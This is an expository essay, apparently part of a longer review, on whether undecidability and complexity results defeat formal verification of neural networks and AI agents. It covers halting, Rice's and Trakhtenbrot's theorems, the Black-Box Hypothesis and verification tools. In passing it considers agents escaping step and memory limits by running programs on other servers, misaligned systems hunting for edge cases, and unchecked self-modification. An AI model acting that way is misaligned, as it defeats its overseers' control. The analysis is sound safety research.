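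Machines with six states already seem much harder. Blanchard and colleagues describe one called Antihydra, whose behaviour depends on a simple sequence. It starts at 8, and each number x is followed by 3x/2 if x is even and by (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. The machine halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probabilistic estimate gives it a chance of less than one in 10 to the power 224 million of ever halting. But nobody has proved that it runs forever, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which is notoriously difficult.

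CSER claims in its reply that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. But nobody designed Antihydra to be difficult; it turned up in a search through all the six-state machines. Nobody has shown that Antihydra is unpredictable in principle, so the claim could still be true as worded, but Antihydra shows that a program can be very hard to predict without anyone intending it.

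Ordinary proof cannot settle how some individual programs behave. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem no proof from ZF can establish this. So the point about quantifiers does not guarantee that a given program's behavior can be proved. A single pass through a network does not have this problem, because a complete list of its inputs and outputs would itself be a proof, though an absurdly long one.

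### Almost all programs

Undecidability would hardly matter in practice if hard cases were rare enough, and one result seems to suggest that they are. *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) proves that, for one common type of Turing machine, an efficient algorithm settles the halting problem for almost all programs. The share it settles approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

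The proof depends on a tape that has a left end, where the head starts. A program with very many states usually enters a new state at each of its early steps. In a randomly chosen program, the instruction for a new state is as likely to move the head left as right, so the head follows a random walk. Such a walk eventually steps off the left end with probability 1, and the computation then stops without reaching the halt state. The algorithm runs each program until it halts, its head falls off the tape, or it repeats a state. In almost every case the head falls off first, and the algorithm can correctly report that the program does not halt.

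So the algorithm succeeds because almost all of these programs break down before they do anything interesting. The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because the head cannot fall off. For that model, Hamkins and Miasnikov settle only the programs with no halt instruction, about 13.5% of the total. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2016), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, reported that the question for two-way tapes was still open. They also point out that claims about "most programs" depend on the programming language, since it is easy to imagine a language in which most programs halt or hang for trivial reasons.

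### Neither random nor written to be verified

Training selects weights that make a network perform well, so the networks people want to use are a tiny and unusual fraction of all possible networks. Even a proof that almost all networks are easy to verify would be little evidence about whether the networks in that fraction are.

No one writes a trained network with verification in mind, either. The designers of seL4 left out everything that could run outside the kernel, partly because, as Heiser notes, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Leroy rewrote textbook algorithms in a style that suited proof and divided the compiler into many small passes. In both projects, people knew what each part was for and could use that knowledge in a proof, whereas the developers of a network usually cannot say what a given weight is for.

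The five-state machines are closer to trained networks in one respect, because nobody designed them either. It is somewhat encouraging that automatic methods settled all but 13 of more than 181 million. But one machine needed a proof of almost 7,000 lines, although its instruction table has only ten entries. That is about 700 lines per entry, compared with about 24 lines of proof per line of C in seL4. This machine is an extreme case, and one cannot extrapolate from it to networks with billions of weights. Whether a trained network has a manageable proof depends on the structure that training gives it, and cannot be determined from the undecidability of the halting problem.

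## Does undecidability return for agents with memory, tools and self-modification?

A single pass through a network always halts, so a verifier could in principle check it by trying every input. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions the model selects, and includes the results in the next call. These actions can include running code or searching the web. Nothing in the loop itself forces it to stop, and the agent can store notes in files that keep growing. With unlimited storage, such a system can carry out any algorithm, so the halting problem applies to it.

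### A language model as a processor

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved this for one model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. On its own, a deterministic model that reads a bounded amount of text is no more powerful than a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans left the weights alone and gave the model an external memory, a table that pairs names with values. A small control program then repeats four steps:

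1. Fetch the current instruction from the memory.
2. Fill in any stored values that the instruction refers to, and give the resulting text to the model as a prompt.
3. Search the model's output for assignments, such as "store 1 at location 42", and make those changes in the memory. One of them selects the next instruction.
4. Stop if the next instruction is "halt", and otherwise start again.

The control program does little more than match patterns in text. Schuurmans restricted it this way so that the system's computing power could not come from the control program alone.

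Schuurmans then wrote instructions that reproduce U₁₅,₂, a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols. That makes 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so only 29 different prompts can occur. He tried all 29, with the model set to always pick its most likely token, and each output was correct. Since every possible step is correct, the whole run matches the Turing machine's, however long it lasts.

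This was also a small but complete verification of a language model. The property concerned only 29 prompts, so trying them all was enough, even though nobody could explain how 540 billion weights produced the outputs. Schuurmans reports that some other models failed, and that he could not get reliable results from "if, then, else" instructions.

### Universality without the external memory

The external table is unnecessary. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) uses only the ordinary process in which a model adds tokens to the end of a text, but lets the text grow longer than the model can read at once. The model reads a short window at the front of the text, its output is added to the end, and the window moves along by one symbol. The model therefore later reads what it wrote, so the text serves as memory. This procedure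 matches a Lag system, a model of computation from 1963 that can simulate any Turing machine.

They translated U₁₅,₂ into a Lag system with 2,027 rules, each of which specifies what to append for a certain pair of symbols. With a single system prompt, a fixed text placed before every input, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied all 2,027 rules correctly. The simulation is slow because moving the Turing machine's head one place to the right takes about n³ steps when there are n symbols in memory. With 1,000 symbols, a single move would require almost a billion calls to the model.

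Undecidability depends on memory that can grow without limit, so a few of the rules must append two symbols instead of one. If every rule appended exactly one symbol while the window moved along by one, the unread text would never grow. The system would then have a finite number of possible configurations for each input, and its halting problem would be decidable.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the Lag system to 1,857 rules, only 14 of which append two symbols, and found a prompt that made a Llama 4 model follow them all. They also obtained the result for untrained networks with random weights, by training only a codebook that translates the system's symbols into network inputs and the network's outputs back into symbols. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but is not the source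 of its universality.

This finding weakens arguments that infer dangerous unpredictability from expressive power, such as the one Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues rely on. A random network is expressive enough for their argument to apply, but it is not a powerful AI in any ordinary sense.

### One fixed system, infinitely many questions

Undecidability applies only to infinite sets of yes-no questions, so it does not apply to a single question about a single program. A universal system gives rise to an infinite set even if its model, prompt and control program never change, because one can ask about each of its infinitely many starting texts. An algorithm that always correctly answered "will this system halt when it starts from this text?" would solve the halting problem. So would one that always correctly answered "will it ever send this message?", if the system sends the message whenever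 a simulated program halts.

This is the best case for the undecidability objection, and it applies to models that already exist. Researchers have built the kind of machine that Alfonseca and colleagues had to assume, one that runs whatever program it receives.

The construction uses prompts designed for that purpose, however, and the problematic starting texts are encoded Turing machines. The result shows that no single method can predict the agent's behavior for every starting text, including those that turn the agent into an interpreter for arbitrary programs. An agent booking a train ticket may still be easy to predict. The result also requires unlimited memory, whereas any actual computer has a finite amount, though an agent that can spend money could rent more.

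### Limits on steps and memory

Operators can avoid undecidability by limiting how long an agent runs. Running a copy of the agent for t steps shows whether it halts or performs a specified harmful action within those steps. Limiting the agent's memory also works. A system with S bits of memory has at most 2ˢ configurations, so if it runs for more than 2ˢ steps without new input, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever.

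Simulating a run takes as long as the run itself, and a general shortcut would be very useful. The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, explains why there isn't one. Roughly, it states that computers can solve some problems in a given amount of time that they cannot solve in substantially less. For bounded halting, the argument is a version of the program Contrary with a clock:

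1. Suppose that a checker B always reports correctly whether a program halts on a given input within t steps, and that B needs far fewer than t steps to do so.
2. Write a program that takes a program's text and uses B to check whether that program halts within t steps when given its own text. If B reports "yes", the new program loops forever. If B reports "no", it halts immediately.
3. Run the new program on its own text. If B reports "yes", the program never halts. If B reports "no", the program halts well before the limit, because B itself was quick. B is wrong in both cases.

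A checker that is always correct must therefore take roughly t steps on some programs. This result does not rest on an unproven assumption, unlike the claim that no efficient algorithm can verify every circuit. But it concerns the worst case, and the program that defeats B contains a copy of B. Other programs are easy to predict. For example, we can tell without running it that a loop that counts to a trillion and then stops will not halt within a million steps.

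Simulating an agent is also difficult because it will read web pages and messages that nobody has written yet, so a verifier would have to try every possible version of them. Even if the agent receives only 100 messages, each either "yes" or "no", there are about 10³⁰ possible runs. The question remains decidable, but simulating every run would take too much computation, as would trying every input to a network.

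A step limit also rules out some useful work, because the agent must abandon any task that takes longer. The limit covers only what happens before the agent stops, but an email it sent can still have effects afterward, and a program it started on somebody else's server can keep running. If the operator restarts the agent with its notes intact, a limit on each session does not limit the total number of steps across sessions. A memory limit has a similar gap when the agent can store data on other machines.

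### Systems designed to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, want developers to build such limits into the system from the start. The paper is the published version of the 2024 preprint in which they applied Rice's theorem to arbitrary AI models. They propose starting from a finite set of components that provably have a property and combining them only through operations that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property. Their example is a neural network, where each layer halts and so does any finite stack of layers.

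Halting suits this method unusually well. Two purchasing programs may each spend no more than £100 but together spend £200, so even a simple combination of programs may not preserve a spending limit. Melo and colleagues do not provide a set of operations that preserves harmlessness.

Melo and colleagues use a filter to make outputs acceptable. A "judge" function checks whether the model's output is acceptable given its input. If it is not, the system returns a fixed output that the judge approves. This guarantees that every final output satisfies the judge, without anyone having to verify the network itself. The guarantee is only as good as the judge. They assume that somebody can write one, but acknowledge that defining it is the main practical difficulty.

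The filter also works only if the model finishes. A language model normally stops when it produces a token that marks the end of its answer, but it may never do so. Deployed systems therefore cut the answer off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent adds another loop around the model, and unless that loop has a limit too, the agent may never stop. Melo and colleagues propose a counter for the whole system that eventually forces it into a final state it cannot leave. They suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps and about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one. A supercomputer running 10¹⁸ steps a second would take two weeks to reach that limit.

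They also suggest giving the system a utility function, a numerical measure of what it should try to achieve, with a penalty that grows over time until it exceeds any possible reward. This is a weaker safeguard than the counter because it makes the system stop only if the system actually maximises that function, which is the sort of fact verification is supposed to establish.

Some properties are undecidable even for programs that always halt, so Melo and colleagues go too far when they write that ensuring halting makes other properties decidable. One such property is "never outputs 1". Given any Turing machine M and input x, we can write a program that, on input n, runs M on x for n steps and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, and it never outputs 1 exactly when M never halts on x. An algorithm that decided this property would therefore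 solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Applying the same step limit to every input restores decidability. A program can read at most t symbols in t steps, so only finitely many differences between inputs can affect it. Their counter imposes such a limit, and their network example has inputs of fixed length, so the designs themselves avoid undecidability.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues in the 2026 preprint cited earlier for its statement of Rice's theorem. He grants that the AI always halts and works in a finite domain, but argues that these conditions move the undecidability elsewhere. He relies on a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects and the relations between them, such as a set of computers and the direct links between them. First-order logic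 expresses statements about such objects using "for every", "there is", "and", "or" and "not".

An algorithm can check whether a given statement is true in a given finite structure by going through all the objects in it. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it is true in all finite structures.

The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, one can write a statement that is true only in structures containing a complete record of a halting run of M. The objects in such a structure represent moments in time and cells of the tape, and the relations specify which symbol is in which cell at each moment. A halting run has a finite record, so the statement is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts. Its negation is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when M runs forever. A search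 through larger and larger finite structures will eventually find a counterexample to the negation if one exists, but no algorithm can confirm the absence of counterexamples in every case where there are none.

Gumbau Mezquita interprets the structures as hardware and operating environments. He concludes that verifying an AI is decidable in one fixed configuration but not across all possible finite configurations. This is a good reply to the claim that finiteness alone removes undecidability, since a collection of finite systems can be infinite.

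A developer can usually set a maximum size, though, which leaves only finitely many configurations to check. Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that checking all configurations up to size n, for every n, amounts to checking all finite structures, but a developer can choose one n and refuse to support anything larger.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that can decide every statement about finite structures, but some statements can still be proved even when there is no maximum size. For example, if every computer in a finite network has a rank and no two share one, then one computer has the highest rank. A proof of a line or two establishes this for networks of every size. A developer needs to prove only the statements in one specification.

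### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's other main result concerns systems that change their own code. He represents self-modification by an operator that takes a program's text and returns the text of its successor. For a safety property P, he asks whether a program keeps its status, meaning that the program and its successor either both have P or both lack it. He makes three assumptions:

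1. The function that the successor computes depends only on the function that the current program computes, and not on how its code is written.
2. A program that runs forever on every input lacks P, and so does its successor.
3. At least one program has P and has a successor that lacks it.

He proves that, under these assumptions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it keeps its status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. The first assumption makes the property semantic. The other two make it non-trivial, because the program that runs forever keeps its status and the program in the third assumption does not.

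He then draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe, even when we know the current version is. This does not follow, and the example he gives to show that his assumptions can be satisfied is a counterexample. In that example, the property is "gives an answer for every input", and the operator turns each program into one that gives no answer for any input except possibly 0. No successor has the property, so an algorithm that always outputs "the next version will lack it" is right about every program that currently has it. The undecidable question in this example is whether the current program has the property.

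The conclusion does hold for other operators. Suppose a system can write any program and then become that program. People may know that the current version is harmless, because it only writes text, but its successor could be any program, so judging the successor is as hard as judging an arbitrary program. This is a reasonable model of unrestricted self-modification, so the result is a serious objection to verifying such a system once, before release, and then letting it rewrite itself freely.

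### Admitting only successors with a proof

A developer can restrict which new versions of a system take over. The system may propose any new version, but must attach a proof that the new version has the safety property and will leave the proof checker in place. The new version takes over only if the checker accepts the proof. As long as the first version is safe and the checker's rules are sound, every later version is safe too. Nobody has to predict which versions the system will propose, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

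Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the check can be quick in this approach, which computer scientists call proof-carrying code. He objects that re-certifying each version does not guarantee correctness in general. But the checker can be sound without being complete, so it does not need such a guarantee for every program.

He also claims that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification. A simple counterexample is a program whose first version doubles a whole number, whose second triples it, whose third multiplies it by four, and so on. The function changes with every version, but a line of algebra proves that, for inputs of zero or more, every version's output is at least as large as its input.

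He also argues that supervision by other AI systems leads to a regress. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches would see only a bounded part of its behaviour, and the system could misbehave elsewhere. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this would need a supervisor of its own. The claim about weaker supervisors is correct for a verifier with black-box access, which can only run the program on chosen inputs. But a proof checker has white-box access, meaning it can also read the code, so it can accept a proof that covers infinitely many inputs without running the program on any of them. It can also remain a small, fixed program while the system it checks becomes more capable.

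### What this reply costs

The restriction to proven successors blocks every safe successor for which nobody finds a proof. Developers of conventional software can often work within this restriction by writing code with the proof in mind, as the seL4 and CompCert teams did. For a system that improves itself by retraining a large network, the restriction might block almost every improvement, because nobody knows how to prove that such a network is harmless. Gumbau Mezquita is right that the guarantee requires giving up generality. The workarounds he lists include restricting the permitted changes, making the system wait for each check, and accepting an inexact guarantee.

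The checker is also hard to replace. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that accepts only proofs in such a system therefore cannot prove that everything a new checker accepts under the same rules is true. Developers would have to keep the old checker or trust the new one on other grounds.

The undecidability objection is stronger when an agent works in an open-ended environment, with no time limit, growing memory and permission to run any code it finds. No algorithm can determine, for every such agent and every starting point, whether it will ever bring about a given outcome. A filter can still block forbidden actions one at a time if someone can recognise them. The filter is much less useful when the harm depends on later events, for example if the agent publishes a program that other people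 keep running for years.

A proof of safety would then have to include assumptions about what those people and their computers will do, and those assumptions could be false even if every step of the proof is correct. Restricting the question to the next ten years would make it decidable in a finite model of the world, but someone would still have to supply the model, and the verifier might have to search an enormous number of possible histories.

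## What is left of Rice's theorem when every program is finite?

The proof of Rice's theorem does not work for circuits, because they always finish. A weaker statement might still hold, with "no efficient algorithm" in place of "no algorithm". It is true for some semantic properties if P ≠ NP, and plainly false for others. Computer scientists have been trying for more than twenty years to describe which properties belong to each group.

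### From circuits to neural networks

Circuit satisfiability (Circuit-SAT), the problem of deciding whether a given circuit outputs 1 on at least one input, is NP-complete. Deciding whether the circuit never outputs 1 is coNP-complete.

The difficulty depends on what the verifier can see. With black-box access, a verifier provably needs on the order of 2ⁿ runs to confirm that a circuit with n input bits never outputs 1, because a single exceptional input could be anywhere. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) point out in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* that nobody has proved a comparable lower bound for a verifier that can also read the gates.

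Neural networks inherit the problem because they can imitate circuits. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If x and y are bits, then

- "not x" is 1 − x,
- "x and y" is ReLU(x + y − 1),
- "x or y" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y).

A ReLU network can therefore copy any circuit gate by gate. But networks also accept fractions. No bit satisfies "(x or x) and (not x or not x)", but the network version outputs 1 when x is one half. The property to be checked can exclude such inputs by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero, which, for x between 0 and 1, happens only at 0 and 1. Anyone who could efficiently verify every ReLU network could then solve Circuit-SAT efficiently.

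Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some input to a ReLU network violates a given property is NP-complete, even when the property consists of linear inequalities and the inputs have a limited range. Each unit in the network is either on (positive input) or off. Once the units that are on are known, the network becomes a linear function, and an efficient algorithm can search for a violating input. A list of those units can therefore serve as a short proof that a violation exists, but a network with k units has up to 2ᵏ such lists.

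### Agarwal's trilemma

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) combines this NP-hardness result with Rice's theorem. The NP-hardness result covers feedforward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, and Rice's theorem covers architectures that can simulate any Turing machine. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so the NP-hardness result is the one that applies to them.

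Agarwal derives a trilemma from this: no verifier can be sound, complete and efficient at once. For feedforward networks, this follows if P ≠ NP. Agarwal's second argument is meant to hold even if P = NP. An efficient verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system might agree on all of them. The verifier would have to give both the same verdict, so it would be wrong about one. Agarwal illustrates this with a family of systems that each output 1 for inputs above some number θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier cannot distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 unless it tries an input between them.

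This second argument works only against black-box verifiers, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself. A verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. If P = NP, an efficient verifier could also answer the question studied by Katz and colleagues by reading the weights, so the second barrier would disappear along with the first.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of two inputs and 32 hidden ReLUs, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which starts from the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. The method is sound and covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them individually, but it is crude because it ignores how values depend on each other. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, it concludes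 only that x − x lies between −1 and 1.

The verifier certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive from 64% upwards. This demonstrates a weakness of interval bounds that other methods do not share, though Agarwal takes it as confirmation of the trilemma. The network is easy to verify exactly. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of the two inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a laptop could check them all almost instantly.

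### Which properties of circuits are hard?

Rice's theorem covers every non-trivial semantic property of programs, but the direct analogue for circuits, that no efficient algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property, is false. A counterexample is "the circuit outputs 0 when every input bit is 0". This property is semantic, and it is non-trivial because some circuits have it and others don't, but running the circuit once on that input decides it.

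Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan noticed this problem and restricted the translation to properties that depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. They proved that every non-trivial property of this kind is hard in a sense slightly weaker than NP-hardness. Later researchers strengthened the result.

Barak and colleagues kept all the semantic properties and changed the meaning of "trivial". In their version, a property is trivial if an efficient algorithm can decide it given only the circuit's size and black-box access to the circuit. "The circuit gives the same output for all zeros as for all ones" is trivial because two runs are enough to decide it, but "The circuit outputs 1 on some input" is not trivial. They conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a semantic property from a circuit's code, then that property is trivial. The algorithms may toss coins and be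 wrong with probability up to one third. They called this conjecture the scaled-down Rice's theorem, and later researchers renamed it the Black-Box Hypothesis.

If true, the hypothesis would limit how much studying a network's weights could help to verify it. An efficient verifier that had to be right about every circuit could not settle any question about behaviour by reading the code unless it could also settle that question by testing. The hypothesis is still open, and proving it would be very hard because it implies P ≠ NP. No efficient algorithm can solve Circuit-SAT with black-box access, so under the hypothesis none could solve it by reading the circuit either.

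### Functions whose code always reveals a secret

Barak and colleagues did refute a more ambitious version of their conjecture, which covers promise problems. In a promise problem, the algorithm has to be right only about circuits of a specified kind. The refutation assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Its main idea needs only two short programs:

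1. Choose two random secret strings, α and β, of k bits each. Program C returns β if its input is α, and a string of zeros for any other input.
2. Program D takes the code of another program, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Otherwise it returns 0.
3. Someone who can only run C and D will almost certainly see nothing but zeros. To get anything else from C, they must guess α. To get a 1 from D, they must submit a program that returns β on α. Each attempt has about one chance in 2ᵏ of succeeding.
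4. Someone who has the code of C can give it to D, which returns 1. If a dummy program that always returned zeros took the place of C, D would almost certainly return 0. The code therefore reveals whether C is the dummy, and running the programs does not.

Scrambling the code of C makes no difference, because any program that computes the same function also returns β on α. Even obscure code describes a function completely and can be given to another program as input, whereas a list of test results does so only if the function is simple enough to learn from tests.

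Barak and colleagues joined C and D into a single program, with an added input bit that selects which one runs. For circuits they needed a further step, because D accepts a fixed number of input bits and the joint circuit's code is longer than that. Their modified D returns an encrypted α. It also accepts pairs of encrypted bits, applies a chosen logical operation to them, and returns the encrypted result. Someone with the code of C can then use D to evaluate C's gates one at a time on the encrypted α, without knowing α, and get an encrypted β. When D receives that encrypted β, it returns α unencrypted. This step requires the assumption about one-way functions because they make the encryption possible.

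In the final construction, a third part of the circuit returns further secrets when it receives α, and these are enough to reconstruct the original code. One of the secrets is a random string whose first bit depends only on the function the circuit computes. An efficient algorithm can find this bit from any version of the code, but with only black-box access, no efficient algorithm can guess it noticeably better than a coin toss. This refutes the conjecture for promise problems.

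This family does not refute the original conjecture, because the conjecture requires a correct answer on every circuit, including those outside the family. An algorithm can extract a candidate for the original code from any circuit, but it would then have to check that the candidate and the circuit agree on every input, which is coNP-complete in general.

This construction also shows that no method can achieve virtual black-box obfuscation for all programs. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it computes the same function but its code reveals as little as possible. Virtual black-box obfuscation requires that anyone with the rewritten code can efficiently compute only what they could by running the program. The impossibility holds even if the method has unlimited time and must hide only one bit. If factoring is hard, it holds even for circuits with a fixed number of layers of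 threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Such circuits closely resemble simple neural networks.

So running a program is not always the only useful thing one can do with it. However, Barak and colleagues describe their example as somewhat contrived, and they built it so that the code would reveal the secret. It provides no method for reading an ordinary network's weights. It also does not rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation, including indistinguishability obfuscation, which matters for the objection from cryptography.

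### What would follow if the hypothesis were false

Disproving the original hypothesis may be nearly as hard as proving it. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that several kinds of counterexample would lead to a surprisingly fast algorithm for Circuit-SAT.

They use a measure called sensitivity. A property is sensitive at an input if changing a circuit's output on that input alone changes whether the circuit has the property. For a circuit with n input bits that always outputs 0, "never outputs 1" is sensitive at all 2ⁿ inputs. High sensitivity makes a property hard to decide by testing, because a test on one input gives no information about a change at another.

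Suppose that an efficient algorithm A can nevertheless decide such a property by reading the code, and that F is a fairly small circuit at which the property is highly sensitive. To find out whether some other circuit, C, ever outputs 1, one can proceed as follows:

1. Use a standard random procedure to turn C into a circuit C′. If C never outputs 1, neither does C′. If C does output 1 somewhere, there is a reasonable chance that C′ outputs 1 on exactly one input.
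2. Shift the inputs of C′ by a random amount, so that this one input, if it exists, is equally likely to be anywhere.
3. Combine F and C′ into a circuit that gives the opposite output to F wherever C′ outputs 1, and the same output everywhere else.
4. Run A on F and on the combined circuit. If the verdicts differ, C outputs 1 somewhere. After enough repetitions without a difference, C very probably never does.

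If there are exponentially many sensitive inputs, this idea leads to a method for Circuit-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every positive c, although it may need a different design for each n. No known method is that fast. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false exactly when Circuit-SAT has a reasonably efficient algorithm.

"Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?" distinguishes two readings of Rice's theorem. The first is that nobody can do anything with a program except run it, and unobfuscatable circuits are evidence against this. The second is that halting is the easiest non-trivial property to decide, since an algorithm for any other would also solve the halting problem. The paper's results support a finite version of the second reading, with Circuit-SAT in place of halting. This version suits safety requirements of the form "never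 does this", because checking one means determining whether any input triggers the behavior.

### Verifiers weaker than the program

The original hypothesis compares efficient algorithms with general circuits. Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, vary both the class of algorithms and the class of circuits, and prove some versions without any unproven assumption. In one version, the verifier is a polynomial-size circuit with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs. Such a verifier cannot correctly decide a semantic property of general circuits unless all circuits have the property or all lack it.

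The proof resembles that of Rice's theorem. Verifiers of this kind cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. For any string y, one can write a circuit that first checks whether y has an odd number of 1s. If it does, the circuit then behaves like a circuit G that has the property. Otherwise, it behaves like a circuit B that lacks the property. A verifier that judged this circuit correctly would thereby determine whether y has an odd number of 1s, which it cannot do.

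Chapman and Williams also prove a version in which the verifier has one layer fewer than the circuits it checks. These results make precise the worry that a verifier might be too weak for the system it examines. But such verifiers cannot even compute a given circuit's output on all zeros. An ordinary computer can run a network as often as its owner likes, so the results do not apply to it. The results also cover only verifiers that receive the code alone, and verification is easier when the verifier receives a proof as well.

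### Hard for some networks

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so it is a weak objection to verifying any particular network. The proof needs only one contrived family of networks, such as networks that copy difficult circuits, and training might never produce anything like them.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, extend NP-hardness results from checking networks to explaining them. They ask whether a ReLU network contains a subnetwork of at most u units that gives the same output as the whole network, either on one input or on all inputs. Both questions are NP-hard. Assuming another widely believed conjecture, there is also no algorithm that confines the faster-than-polynomial growth in running time to a set of quantities that includes the layer width, the size of the weights and the size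 of the subnetwork.

The proof converts a graph of points and connecting lines into a four-layer network. The network has a sufficiently small subnetwork exactly when the graph contains k points that are all joined to one another. This rules out an efficient method that always finds the smallest subnetwork, but there is no particular reason to expect a trained network to encode a hard graph problem.

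In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. Yao argues that worst cases are the right standard for advanced AI because a capable, misaligned system will search for edge cases and so turn every deployment into a worst case.

Yao's argument conflates the worst input with the worst network. A misaligned system, or a person attacking one, may look for the worst input, but a proof that a network never outputs 1 already covers every input. NP-hardness concerns the worst network, and choosing unusual inputs does not make a network's weights any harder to verify. The argument would be stronger if the adversary could choose the weights, as an AI system designing its successor might.

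Yao also claims that the difficulty persists when a small rate of error is acceptable. The theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest possible non-zero error rate, which is one in 2ᵐ for a system with m input bits, counting all inputs equally. Yao concludes that a tolerance of one in a billion falls in this hard range for any sufficiently complex system. This is backwards, because the range shrinks as m grows and excludes one in a billion for m above 30. Random testing works at that tolerance, since three billion random tests have about a 95% chance of finding a failure if a system fails on more than one in a billion inputs. Such tests provide little protection against someone who searches for the remaining failures, which is a good reason to want a proof.

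### What verification tools can do

Verification tools for neural networks rely on most instances being easier than the worst case. Over a limited range of inputs, many ReLUs are always on and many others are always off, so a tool has to consider both possibilities only for the rest. The usual method, called branch and bound, first computes bounds on the network's output. If these are too loose to prove the property, the tool splits the problem into cases, either by setting an undecided ReLU to on or off or by dividing an input's range. It repeats this on each case until it has proved them all, found a violation or run out of time. The number of cases can double with each split, which is why the running time can be exponential.

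Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest one, in which eleven teams entered 13 tools. The problem set contained 553 networks and 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits added up to 147.5 hours, or about two and a half minutes per instance. These are some of the problems:

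| Task | Weights and other parameters | Inputs | Instances | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| Image recognition with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
| Image recognition (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
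| Image recognition (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

A typical property is local robustness, which means that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs from a particular photograph by no more than a set amount at each pixel. A proof of this covers far more images than anyone could test.

Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for an incorrect one, and scored zero if they gave no answer in time. These rules favour sound tools that sometimes fail to answer. One entrant, SobolBox, mostly samples inputs and will report that a property holds without proving it. Its developer describes those reports as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox finished twelfth. α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds on graphics processors with branch and bound, won. Vibecheck came second. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using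 Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input, which the organisers check by running the network on it. A report that the property holds has no equally simple check, so the organisers accept it unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. This is the difference between NP and coNP in practice, and a bug in a verifier could therefore produce a false assurance that nobody notices.

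Rounding causes another difficulty, because many tools reason about exact real numbers while a computer runs the network with finite precision. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary can be valid on one implementation but not on another. Unless the tool accounts for rounding, a proof about the exact network may not hold for the one people use.

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, whereas large language models have many billions. A network's inclusion in the problem set does not mean that a tool can verify it. Difficulty also depends on the number of inputs. Some networks with 67 million parameters have only two inputs, which leaves a much smaller space to search.

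The properties are also much simpler than most requirements on a language model. They are inequalities between numbers, usually over a small region around one input, whereas a requirement like "never helps anyone build a weapon" would need a precise definition and a proof that covers every possible prompt.

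## What does cryptographic hardness add to the objection?

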